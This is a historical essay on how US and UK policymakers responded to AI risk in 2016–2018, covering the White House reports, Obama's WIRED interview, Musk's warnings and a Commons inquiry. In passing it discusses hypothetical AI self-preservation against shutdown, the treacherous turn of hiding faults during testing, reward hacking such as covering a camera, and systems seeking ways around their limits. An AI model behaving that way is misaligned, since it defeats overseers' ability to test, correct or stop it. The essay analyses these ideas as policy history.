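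The number of people who took part was slightly lower than this figure. In the published collection, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one person appears three times in a row, and another sent the same comment twice. Some replies are a single line, such as "Use Clarke's three laws!", which presumably meant Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A truck driver feared for his job. One citizen asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, then imagined a machine that knew people could switch it off and did not want them to. This was a rough version of Bostrom's point about self-preservation, though the citizen thought a machine would have to become self-aware first.

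The organisations concerned with AI risk sent longer answers. Bostrom, replying for the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed four research topics that he called "shovel ready". Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also in the paper by Amodei and colleagues. A third was interruptibility, or how to build a system that has no incentive to resist being stopped. The institute had just published work on this with DeepMind. The fourth was value learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour, even though people are not perfectly rational. A government can fund work on all four of these technical problems without first deciding when AGI will arrive.

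Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, also asked for research that brought together specialists in machine learning, software verification and the mathematics of goal-directed agents. He recommended that policymakers encourage AI developers to cooperate rather than race one another, but he opposed "broad regulatory interventions" because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and because AI could save lives in the meantime. His colleague Andrew Critch sent a separate reply about training researchers. Computer security teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems, and Critch wanted AI researchers to learn the same habit.

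Anthony Aguirre, writing for the Future of Life Institute, explained why a market might neglect research on the wider dangers of AI. Companies earn money from more capable AI and reinvest it in research, but nobody earns much from studying those dangers. He asked for public funding for a long list of topics, including the research agendas of MIRI and of Amodei and colleagues.

In his comments to the White House, Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who had co-founded CSER, drew on the mathematician I. J. Good, who had tried in the 1960s to estimate the economic value of an "ultraintelligent machine". Good started from an estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to Britain, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or £100,000 trillion. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might instead do equally great harm. Good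 thought the question deserved serious attention outside science fiction, a point Price repeated.

The professional societies were sceptical about superintelligence. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, told OSTP that most AI researchers doubted the kind of superintelligence described in Bostrom's book. Sven Koenig replied for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists. He blamed the media for featuring "celebrity non-experts" and wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. Musk and Hawking had brought AI risk to public attention, but their involvement also gave researchers a reason to dismiss it.

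AAAI nevertheless asked the government to create and fund a discipline of AI safety engineering, and to consider limits on the speed and scale at which AI systems make decisions. This was closer to regulation than anything MIRI proposed. The two organizations differed in how they thought about loss of control. Smith held that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine, so existing safety engineering applies. Critch expected a powerful system to look for ways around the limits people placed on it, as a human intruder does. Testing for expected conditions, as engineers do when they test a bridge against expected loads, is not enough for a system that searches for weaknesses they have missed.

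The US Chamber of Commerce and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, were more dismissive. Tim Day wrote for the Chamber that people who fear rogue AI imagine machines with their own will and consciousness. But Soares had explicitly rejected this picture in his response. He worried about systems that pursue the goals their programmers gave them "all too well", which requires no consciousness. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center had a better argument, that nobody could quantify the risk and that regulators should weigh the harms and benefits they can demonstrate. That rule works for familiar products, but it would also prevent a government from preparing for any danger that has not yet caused harm. Hagemann still quoted with approval the Future of Life Institute's call for more research on AI safety.

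The companies were less hostile than the Chamber. Google and its sister company X, a research laboratory, endorsed the research problems in the paper by Amodei and colleagues, and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on aligning AI with its users' values. A respondent from Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". These excerpts come from MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, which quotes 14 responses that MIRI's staff chose because they dealt with safety or the long term. Most of the 161 responses were probably about other subjects.

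Nearly all the organisations opposed broad regulation of AI. Facebook asked for a "light-touch" approach, and the Niskanen Center wanted regulators not to intervene. MIRI was also opposed, so officials could reject broad regulation without going against the advice of the people most worried about AI.

### The case for "little impact"

The White House published its conclusions on 12 October 2016 in two documents, a policy report and a plan for federal research. On the same day, WIRED published an interview in which Barack Obama discussed AGI, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee released its own report on AI. The White House probably timed its reports for a science and technology conference in Pittsburgh the next day, where Obama was to discuss AI, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Commons committee sets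 its own timetable, so its release on the same day was almost certainly a coincidence.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the policy report, came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. The subcommittee that wrote it, co-chaired by Felten, had members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Pentagon and the CIA. The report has 23 recommendations, on subjects from air traffic control to autonomous weapons. AGI takes up about a page near the beginning.

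That page is a fair, short account of the worry. Officials described how an intelligent machine might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until people were "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". But they presented this scenario as a subject of science fiction that "some influential industry leaders" had recently raised. They contrasted it with the hopeful view "held by many researchers" and did not mention that some researchers held the darker view too.

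Officials agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI would not arrive "for at least decades". They concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy" because, they argued, the right policies in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and to invest in research on more advanced systems and how people might manage them.

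The logic is sound, because if one policy is best in either case, the government can adopt it without deciding who is right about superintelligence. The premise that one policy is best in either case was also more plausible in 2016 than it may seem now. FHI and MIRI had mainly asked for research, much of it on problems that Google also wanted to solve. When Bowerman's group met British officials in 2014, it had little to suggest beyond further study.

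But people who recommend the same policy can disagree greatly about how much of it is needed. Two people may both recommend a flood wall, but the one who expects a bigger flood will want a higher wall. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. How much of the next billion should go to safety depends heavily on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and the report doesn't suggest an amount.

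The argument is harder to defend on the speed of AI progress, because the right policy depends on whether the fears are justified. In the report, officials favored faster progress and quoted the president's chief economist, Jason Furman, whose biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". This is good policy if the fears are unjustified, but if they are justified, faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem, as Bostrom had told the House of Lords in 2014.

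Work on present-day failures may also leave people unprepared for the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Moore had argued in Pittsburgh that the most effective way to prevent unintended results was to list the bad outcomes and test for each. Such tests would catch many ordinary faults, but not a fault that a system conceals during testing. None of the 23 recommendations addresses Soares's concern about a race between developers.

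Officials therefore concluded more than the argument supports. It justifies funding safety research without waiting for agreement about superintelligence, but it does not show that superintelligence is irrelevant to how much the government should spend or how fast AI should develop.

### Evidence the White House borrowed

Although the report gave long-term concerns little weight, it drew on a good deal of work by people who held them. To show how the government might forecast progress, it cited a survey of AI researchers by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. The survey found that 80% of respondents expected human-level AI eventually, and that half thought it at least 50% likely by 2040. Most also expected it to surpass human intelligence later.

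In the report's covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called general human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the survey, which gave even odds by 2040, only four years later. Officials dealt with the conflict by calling the survey's predictions "highly uncertain".

They had reason to be cautious about the survey by Müller and Bostrom, who had asked 549 people in four groups and received 170 answers. Of these, 115 came from people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, and who were more likely than other researchers to take the idea seriously. Another 29 came from the list of most-cited researchers that Beckstead and Ord had used in 2014. But the report cites no better survey to support the consensus it adopted, which it attributes to private-sector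 experts, many of whom had a commercial interest in keeping the public calm.

In a footnote, the report also cited a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive. Most put AGI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made. MIRI called this a MIRI paper, though Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at FHI. So researchers who took AI risk seriously had given the White House one of its best reasons to distrust forecasts of AGI. The same footnote mentions a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. If that is right, it also counts against a confident forecast that AGI is at least decades away.

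Since nobody could predict the date, officials looked for warning signs. They had asked researchers at the workshops how the government could tell that AGI was approaching, and sorted the answers into three types:

- A single system might handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that does all the housework as well as a person.
- One method might replace several that AI then used for different purposes.
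- Researchers might solve a specific technical problem. The usual example was transfer learning, in which a model that has learned to translate English into Spanish can quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

Recommendation 10 was that Felten's subcommittee should monitor these milestones and report on them to senior officials. Others were that the government should watch progress abroad and that companies should say when a milestone was near. Such monitoring partly answered the objection to "little impact", because officials with a policy suited to the near term need some signal that the near term is ending. In 2014, Bostrom and his colleagues had asked the British government for horizon-scanning, but the American recommendations were much more specific.

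The plan depended on information that companies could withhold. Officials acknowledged that competition might make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow. They also did not say what the government should do when AI reached a milestone, such as the one on transfer learning. Large language models have since reached that milestone, because a single model can translate between many languages and write poems in them.

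*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had the most visible influence. Several workshop speakers had mentioned it, and the National Science and Technology Council quoted its descriptions of all five problems in full less than four months after it came out. Amodei had spoken in Pittsburgh, and Google had recommended the paper in its comments. Bostrom's submission covered some of the same topics, but officials quoted the paper, which was written by researchers from companies and universities.

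They also changed its meaning slightly by summing up the difficulty, after the quotation, as how to give machines "common sense". That description fits the wet mop, because a robot that understood electricity would keep the mop away from the socket, but it does not fit reward hacking. A robot might understand that its owner wants a clean room and still cover its camera, because its reward depends on what it sees. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a more intelligent machine need not have better goals, so greater understanding alone would not solve the problem.

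AAAI's request for a funded discipline of safety engineering had a similar outcome. Recommendation 19 calls for "a mature field of AI safety engineering", but it assigns the task to AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies, and does not mention money.

### The research plan and its aftermath

The companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, went further by making the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies. Most of that strategy concerns systems that can explain their decisions, pass rigorous tests and withstand attacks. According to Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, the plan was meant to guide federal spending on AI research, and Jason Matheny, the head of an intelligence research agency, helped lead the work on it.

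In a passage on long-term safety, the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan said that AI systems might one day improve themselves by rewriting their own software, and called for research to keep such systems safe. This research would develop monitors to check whether a system still follows its designers' original goals, ways to confine a system during tests, methods for learning what users value, and values that a system would keep even after modifying itself. MIRI and FHI had worked on these subjects for years. The policy report had treated machines that improve themselves as a speculative possibility, but the research plan made them a topic that federal agencies could fund. The plan did not give any agency money for this research or require one to take it up.

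MIRI called the policy report "very promising" and found its recommendations on AGI reasonable. Its staff singled out the advice to invest in research on long-term capabilities and the references to papers they knew. Soares had asked for research and no broad regulation, so MIRI had received much of what it wanted. Its approval is limited evidence that the report was adequate, because after years on the margins MIRI had reason to be pleased with any serious mention of AGI by the White House.

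Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) complained that officials had "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators, and picked out "more research is needed" as a key phrase. This fairly describes how the White House report treats superintelligence. Officials gave a reason for waiting, but they set no date or event for revisiting the question.

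The clearest result was a further report, on automation and jobs. Recommendation 15 had asked for it by the end of the year, and officials from five White House offices produced *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (White House, 2016) on 20 December. Obama left office a month later, but the subcommittee on AI continued, and NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, still listed it in 2018. It is harder to tell whether the subcommittee kept watching for milestones, because the earlier report had only asked it to consider telling the public.

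The research plan lasted longer than the policy report. In September 2018 the Trump administration used NITRD's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) to ask the public whether to revise the plan. The Biden administration issued another version in 2023. In 2025, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, the second Trump administration asked how to rewrite that version to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI".

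## Obama's WIRED interview and Musk's warnings to politicians, 2016–2018

### A president as guest editor

In their October 2016 report, White House officials attributed fears about superintelligence to unnamed "influential industry leaders." Barack Obama named one such leader, Elon Musk, in a WIRED interview published the same day.

The interview grew out of Obama's enthusiasm for technology. In the spring of 2016, one of his advisers approached WIRED's editor, Scott Dadich, about working together. Dadich wanted more than a question-and-answer piece and went to Washington to invite Obama to edit the November issue, according to an account quoted in Roush (2016), *How Wired was guest edited by President Obama*. The president's team brought pages of ideas, and they settled on "frontiers" as the theme. CNN (2016) reported that when WIRED announced the issue on 30 August, it listed AI and space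 travel among the "final frontiers". Obama wrote that he had not hesitated to accept, even at the height of an election season, explaining, "I love this stuff" (quoted in VOA News, *'Wired' Magazine Edited by Obama Goes Online*).

Obama also chose his conversation partner, Joi Ito, an entrepreneur who directed the MIT Media Lab. The lab connects computer science with fields such as law and philosophy. Ito traced the choice to Sam Kass in Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. Kass, Obama's former chef and nutrition adviser, had become a fellow at the lab and was among those who told the president he should meet Ito. Obama and Ito had a long lunch on 8 October 2015 with Megan Smith and other technology officials, and AI was one of many subjects. When White House staff later discussed whom to invite for the WIRED conversation, Obama asked for Ito again.

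According to MIT News, Ito's message for Obama was that AI had become "very much a societal thing" and that people had to build social values into it. Superintelligence was not his main concern. The president therefore discussed AI risk with a journalist and a guest who both knew of the argument, but neither of whom had worked on it.

### Obama's answer, step by step

The three men met in the Roosevelt Room of the White House in August 2016 and talked for more than an hour. Obama began with specialised AI, which he said had been "seeping into our lives" without people noticing. He expected it to make the economy more productive but worried that it could eliminate jobs, suppress wages and increase inequality. He said general AI was "a reasonably long way away", a judgement he credited to his top science advisers, as Crosbie reported for the news site Inverse.

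In the exchange that the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted, Dadich then mentioned "folks like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom" who worried that AI could outpace people's ability to understand it, and asked how to protect humanity. This was a loose version of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom mainly feared that a machine would pursue the wrong goal, which could happen even if its developers understood how it worked. Neither Dadich nor Obama brought up goals.

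Obama first discussed what he called the more immediate concern. He reasoned that if a computer could play Go, an algorithm that maximised profits on the New York Stock Exchange was probably within reach, and whoever built it first could bring down the market. Someone might also build an algorithm to find the nuclear codes and launch missiles. Both dangers come from people misusing a machine or being careless with it. But Obama came close to Bostrom's point when he added that the missile algorithm would be a problem if it taught itself, worked very well and had only one job. That also describes the paperclip machine, although its developers meant no harm.

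He then said his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry instead about hostile governments and groups breaking into systems, which he considered "not conceptually different" from existing work on cybersecurity. He introduced the directive with "I think", so it was probably a summary of his priorities and not a formal order. The comparison with cybersecurity works for misuse, where defenders can try to keep an attacker out, but less well for AI risk, where the dangerous system may be one its own developers are running.

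Obama did not dismiss the longer-term worry about superintelligence. In a passage that MIRI quoted, he said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who are concerned about it, and he saw some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it was three or five decades away, or might never come, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. Felten's subcommittee recommended similar monitoring in October. Felten's workshops had asked researchers for such milestones before the interview, so Obama was probably repeating an idea from his own staff.

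Ito generally agreed, but said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He thought general AI would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama laughed and replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord" who could pull the plug when they saw it about to happen.

It would be unfair to treat Obama's joke as policy, but it rests on the same assumption as the benchmarks, that people will recognise the danger in time and still be able to act. Bostrom's treacherous turn casts doubt on whether they will recognise it in time, and his point about self-preservation on whether they will still be able to act. A few weeks before the interview, Bostrom had sent the White House his proposal for research on interruptibility, but there is no sign that it reached the president.

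Dadich also asked whether AI could create a new kind of arms race. Obama said that international norms and ways of verifying them were "in [their] infancy" for both AI and cybersecurity, and that the line between attack and defence was blurred. He thought the United States, as the leading cyberpower, should offer to restrain itself if others did the same, though he doubted that Russia, China and Iran shared its values. This went further than the White House report, which made no recommendation about a race between developers. But Obama had only three months left in office when the interview came out.

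His estimate of the time available now looks too long. In September 2026, Obama welcomed an agreement among the heads of the leading AI companies that they needed to slow down. Gil (2026), in *Barack Obama*, quoted him calling this a "good and necessary first step". He still rejected the label "doomer", which he defined as someone who thinks AI will inevitably destroy humanity. However, he now counted catastrophe among the possible outcomes and said that the technology's potential impact was "not overhyped", according to Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026).

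### What Musk told the president

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), by Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, gives the fullest account of the meeting behind Obama's remark. Isaacson writes that Musk began to worry about AI in 2012, when Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told him that machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work, and later tried to stop Google from buying the company. He then held a series of dinners on AI safety and asked to see Obama, who met him one-on-one in May 2015. Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but Musk realised that the president would not do anything about it.

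For years this story rested mainly on Musk's word. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX (Fortune, 2023). He repeated the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded, testifying, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI." OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Savitt was trying to show that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever someone else was in control. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the dispute was about OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict does not settle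 what happened at the White House.

Obama's remark to WIRED was a partial answer to Savitt, because it showed that by 2016 the president associated Musk with fear of superintelligence. A fuller answer came in December 2026, when Obama said that Musk had met him at the White House in 2015 and warned that AI could destroy humanity if nobody took precautions, according to a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu carried in Haberler's *Obama, Musk'ın 2015'te yapay zeka riski uyarısı yaptığını açıkladı* (2026). Musk said that he had wanted the government to set up a safety regulator for AI. Both men now describe the warning, and Obama had no obvious reason to make Musk look good. The evidence that Musk asked for a regulator is weaker, because it still comes mainly from him.

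The request failed. Obama told WIRED that government should have "a relatively light touch" while a technology was young, invest heavily in research, and become more involved as the technology matured. The White House opened its AI inquiry a year after the meeting, but nothing connects the two, and the officials who ran the inquiry had their own reasons for it.

The meeting may have mattered more outside government. In Isaacson's account, Musk turned to Sam Altman after meeting Obama, and the two agreed to found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. At the trial, Musk instead traced the company's origin to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines. The two accounts are compatible, since Musk's distrust of Google and his failure to interest the president in a regulator together gave him good reason to start a competitor.

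### The governors' meeting of July 2017

Musk made his next well-known appeal to politicians in public, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. The association brings together the governors of all the states, from both parties. On 15 July 2017, Musk answered questions there from Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada. Before he spoke about AI, he asked some of the governors to lift the state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017).

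AI risk came up through a question about jobs, as it nearly had at the House of Lords in 2014. Vision Systems Design's *Artificial intelligence a risk to human civilization, says Elon Musk* (2017) reported that Sandoval asked whether robots would take people's work. Musk then called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Morris's *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (2017) noted that Musk seemed unusually subdued. Musk told the governors, who had no way to check his claim, that he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it.

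Musk argued that people would not know how to react to AI "until people see robots going down the street killing people", because the danger seemed so ethereal. Futurism's *Elon Musk* quoted him as saying that AI was therefore a rare case in which governments had to regulate before the harm, since by the time they reacted it would be too late. In 2014, Bostrom and his colleagues had given British officials the same reason for acting early. But the image of killer robots, even as an example of what people wrongly wait for, poorly illustrated Bostrom's treacherous turn.

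Musk weakened his case by not specifying the rules he wanted. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear a call for regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. A few days later, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory, made a similar objection in an interview with TechCrunch. He argued that a regulation must change somebody's behaviour, and asked whose behaviour Musk wanted to change. Brooks also complained that the people who called AI an existential threat generally did not work in AI.

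Ducey and Brooks had found a real gap, but governments could still have acted. For example, they could have required companies to report what their systems could do, which would have helped with the monitoring the White House had recommended. Musk soon asked for less. By August, according to Fortune (2017), he was saying that governments should study AI, which was close to what Beckstead and Ord had asked of Britain.

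The best-known critic of Musk's warning was Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, who called talk of doomsday irresponsible. Researchers' views were more varied than the headlines suggested, and Discover magazine wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* that it was "far from delusional" to voice such fears. No governor in the audience is known to have set up an AI regulator because of the speech.

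### California and the Asilomar principles

A state legislature did take a position the following year, but on a document that researchers had written. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute had gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar, in California, where they drew up 23 principles covering AI research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The last principle is that people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation. Another is that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures.

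On 5 April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution to endorse the principles. He told Techwire, a news site about government technology, that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". To show that the principles were respectable, he first cited the researchers who led AI at Facebook, Google and Apple, who had signed them, and then Musk and Hawking, who had endorsed them.

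The resolution met no recorded opposition, and Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The resolution passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate, unanimously, on 30 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) lists six minutes of discussion on the Assembly floor and five in the Senate, after longer committee hearings.

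The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) passed so easily partly because it required nothing of anyone. It expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy, but created no regulator, offence or budget. Members could also vote for the whole list because they liked the parts on privacy or shared prosperity, so their votes are poor evidence of what they thought about superintelligence.

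Even so, the vote put a statement about superintelligence into an official document less than two years after the White House had said that such concerns should have little impact on policy. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI widely known, the Assembly voted 74–0 for a second resolution, which then went to the Senate's judiciary committee (Plural Policy, *ACR 96*, 2023). Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as "virtually identical" to the first, and despite five years of rapid progress in AI, its sponsors had not turned any of the principles into a rule.

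### What fame achieved

Fame was the main reason AI risk got attention. Dadich named Musk before Bostrom, although Bostrom had supplied much of the argument and Musk had recommended Bostrom's book. Obama mentioned only Musk in his reply. Without Musk, a journalist would have been much less likely to ask a president about a philosopher's book. Kiley's mention of Musk and Hawking suggests that their names still reassured politicians in 2018.

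It also brought Musk a private meeting with the president, access that no researcher is known to have had. The drawback was that he went alone. Bostrom or Russell could have explained why switching off a machine might not work, and FHI could have proposed research for the government to fund. Musk had a warning and a general wish for regulation. Bowerman's group had similarly arrived in Whitehall with little to suggest.

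White House officials wrote the industry leaders' warnings into their report mainly to set them aside, while California's lawmakers adopted principles that Musk had endorsed but not written. No government decision in these years can be traced to him. He had more effect by funding research grants in 2015 and the founding of OpenAI than by giving speeches.

Many researchers thought the warnings did harm. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery had complained to the White House about prominent people from outside the field, and similar complaints continued. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with leading AI researchers, Ford (2018) wrote that none of the very prominent public figures giving such warnings were "actual AI experts", and singled out Musk for "especially extreme rhetoric".

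They were right about the credentials, but there is little evidence that the warnings frightened politicians into bad policy. Obama told his security team to worry about other things, and Ducey argued back. If the warnings misled officials, they more likely misled them about who held the view. The White House report had linked the fears to industry leaders, although Russell, a leading computer scientist, had been making the case for research on AI control since 2014. Because Musk was the view's best-known advocate, officials could more easily mistake a disagreement among experts for one between experts and celebrities.

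## The House of Commons inquiry of 2016

### Why MPs took up AI

On 22 March 2016, six weeks before the White House announced its workshops, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. The immediate cause, according to the committee's final report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), was that the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when the committee asked for one. The background on the committee's inquiry page, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, is entirely about robotics, one of the "Eight Great Technologies" in which ministers hoped Britain would lead.

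The committee asked for evidence on jobs and skills, whether Britain was using the technology, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. Anyone who wanted to raise AI risk had to do so under the last topic. The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses over two days.

### What the AI risk organisations wrote

FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and FLI, four of the five organisations that worked on AI risk in these years, sent a joint submission. Their main proposal was a "Warnock-Style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s, and Parliament later created a regulator for fertility treatment. The four organisations argued that a similar body would make the best use of Britain's expertise on the implications of AI.

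Unlike Bowerman's group in 2014, the four organisations had a concrete proposal. A government could set up a commission, and there was a respectable precedent for one. But Warnock had dealt with a treatment that doctors were already giving to patients, while a commission on AGI would have had to consider a technology that did not exist. The proposal left the commission's members to decide what to do about it.

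The Global Priorities Project also wrote separately, as did Simon Beard of CSER and Huw Price, both from Cambridge. Price's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* covered only the long term. He used the same passages from I. J. Good that he would send to the White House that summer. He also quoted Alan Turing, Good's wartime colleague, who had said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

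Price argued that the incentive had changed since Good's time. He said nobody knew how long the path to AGI was, but every step would make money or improve security, so companies and governments would keep taking those steps by default. He thought AGI might be only decades away and cited the survey by Müller and Bostrom.

Price argued that because nobody could say when the important developments would come, a single government decision would probably come at the wrong time. He therefore recommended a permanent body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI and keep companies, academics and officials talking to one another. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term, because otherwise short-term concerns would always push the larger questions aside. This proposal was more specific than Beckstead and Ord's 2014 call for horizon-scanning, though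 Price did not say what the body should do if it saw AGI coming.

### The professors' evidence

The committee held its first hearing on 24 May 2016. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, Conservative MP for Oxford West and Abingdon, opened with Musk's 2014 remark at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". She said others thought general AI was still decades away, and asked the first panel what was realistic.

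The panel's four witnesses had strong credentials in AI, robotics or engineering. Nick Jennings represented the Royal Society's working group on machine learning and had recently been a government chief scientific adviser. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College spoke for AAAI. Rob Buckingham ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Philip Nelson chaired Research Councils UK, the partnership of the main public research funders.

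Jennings answered that narrow AI was already in everyone's phone, but that general AI of the kind seen in films was "an extremely long way away". Blackwood asked Nelson whether there was any AI that researchers should not develop. He did not name any and talked instead about standards and regulation. He said people are comfortable with flying because they know an authority regulates it and investigates every accident.

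Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked how anyone could be sure that a system which learns and adapts is learning what its makers intended. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Jennings said that engineers can prove certain things about fixed software if they are willing to pay for it, but that nobody really knew how to do this in general for software that changes as it learns. Nelson agreed and called it "a fundamental problem in science".

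Graham Stringer, also Labour, then apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question". He wanted to know whether AI could get out of control, as it does in the film, "even in the middle distance", and if not, why not. Buckingham said it would be unwise to rule out great changes over a very long time, but that science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Jennings was more definite, saying that no one in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime because it was so difficult and "we just do not know how to do it". That is a good reason to think a technology will not arrive next year, but a much weaker reason to think it will not arrive within the lifetime of anyone present.

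Stringer pressed the panel about the more distant future. Nelson replied that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away". This was unconvincing, because a regulator has to be able to check what a system will do, and Nelson had just agreed that nobody knew how to check systems that learn, but no MP pointed this out. Dowd asked whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Blackwood then ended the session by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

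### Owen Cotton-Barratt's evidence

The second panel consisted of Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who came to talk about autonomous weapons, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI. Blackwood asked them, as she had asked the professors, how close general-purpose intelligent machines were.

Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident, but reported that across several surveys the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. If the surveys were even roughly right, many people in the room could expect to live to see AGI. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists about it, but said they also knew the technology better than outsiders. He did not mention that few researchers had answered some of these surveys, or that many respondents to the best-known one already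 took AGI seriously. Still, he gave MPs a range of dates and a reason for caution about them. The first panel had offered only its own judgement, and because the professors had finished giving evidence, nobody asked them about the difference.

Blackwood repeated the 10% figure to Moyes without the caveats, then asked him whether it was helpful for Hawking and other scientists to write that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Moyes said he had no idea about the future of general AI. Cotton-Barratt explained the thinking behind Hawking's warning, which was that a technology that might transform society deserves early study, even if it is decades away, because people may be able to make the good outcomes more likely.

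When Blackwood asked what the immediate questions for legislators were, Cotton-Barratt told her it was too early for a definitive answer on the long term and that MPs "should not be trying to create one". But rules tend to stick once they are in place, so he advised Parliament to try to make sure that any rules it made for the AI of the next few years would still work after "possibly quite radical improvements in capabilities". This was useful advice. Like him, White House officials accepted that governments should deal first with the AI they had, but that October they wrote that long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

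Stringer asked how anyone could verify that a system which can learn and plan was still doing what its makers intended. Cotton-Barratt said there should be more research on that question. He distinguished between a system that its programmers understand, one that its users understand and one that any member of the public can look up. Stringer asked whether a lack of transparency would limit practical uses such as surgery. "It could," Cotton-Barratt replied, and Stringer called that a political answer. Cotton-Barratt then said that patients might accept an opaque machine if the statistics showed it was safer, but that they would be giving something up, and that researchers should work on transparency as well as performance.

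Blackwood suggested that the public might come to trust an independent check on a learning system without understanding the system itself. She asked whether it was too early for such work or too few people were doing it. "It is mostly that not enough people are doing it," Cotton-Barratt said. He admitted that it would be too early with most technologies, because safety research gets easier once engineers have something to test. He made an exception for AI only because its effects might be so extreme. This was the weak point of his case, since an MP who doubted that AI would transform the world had no reason to accept the exception, but nobody raised this objection.

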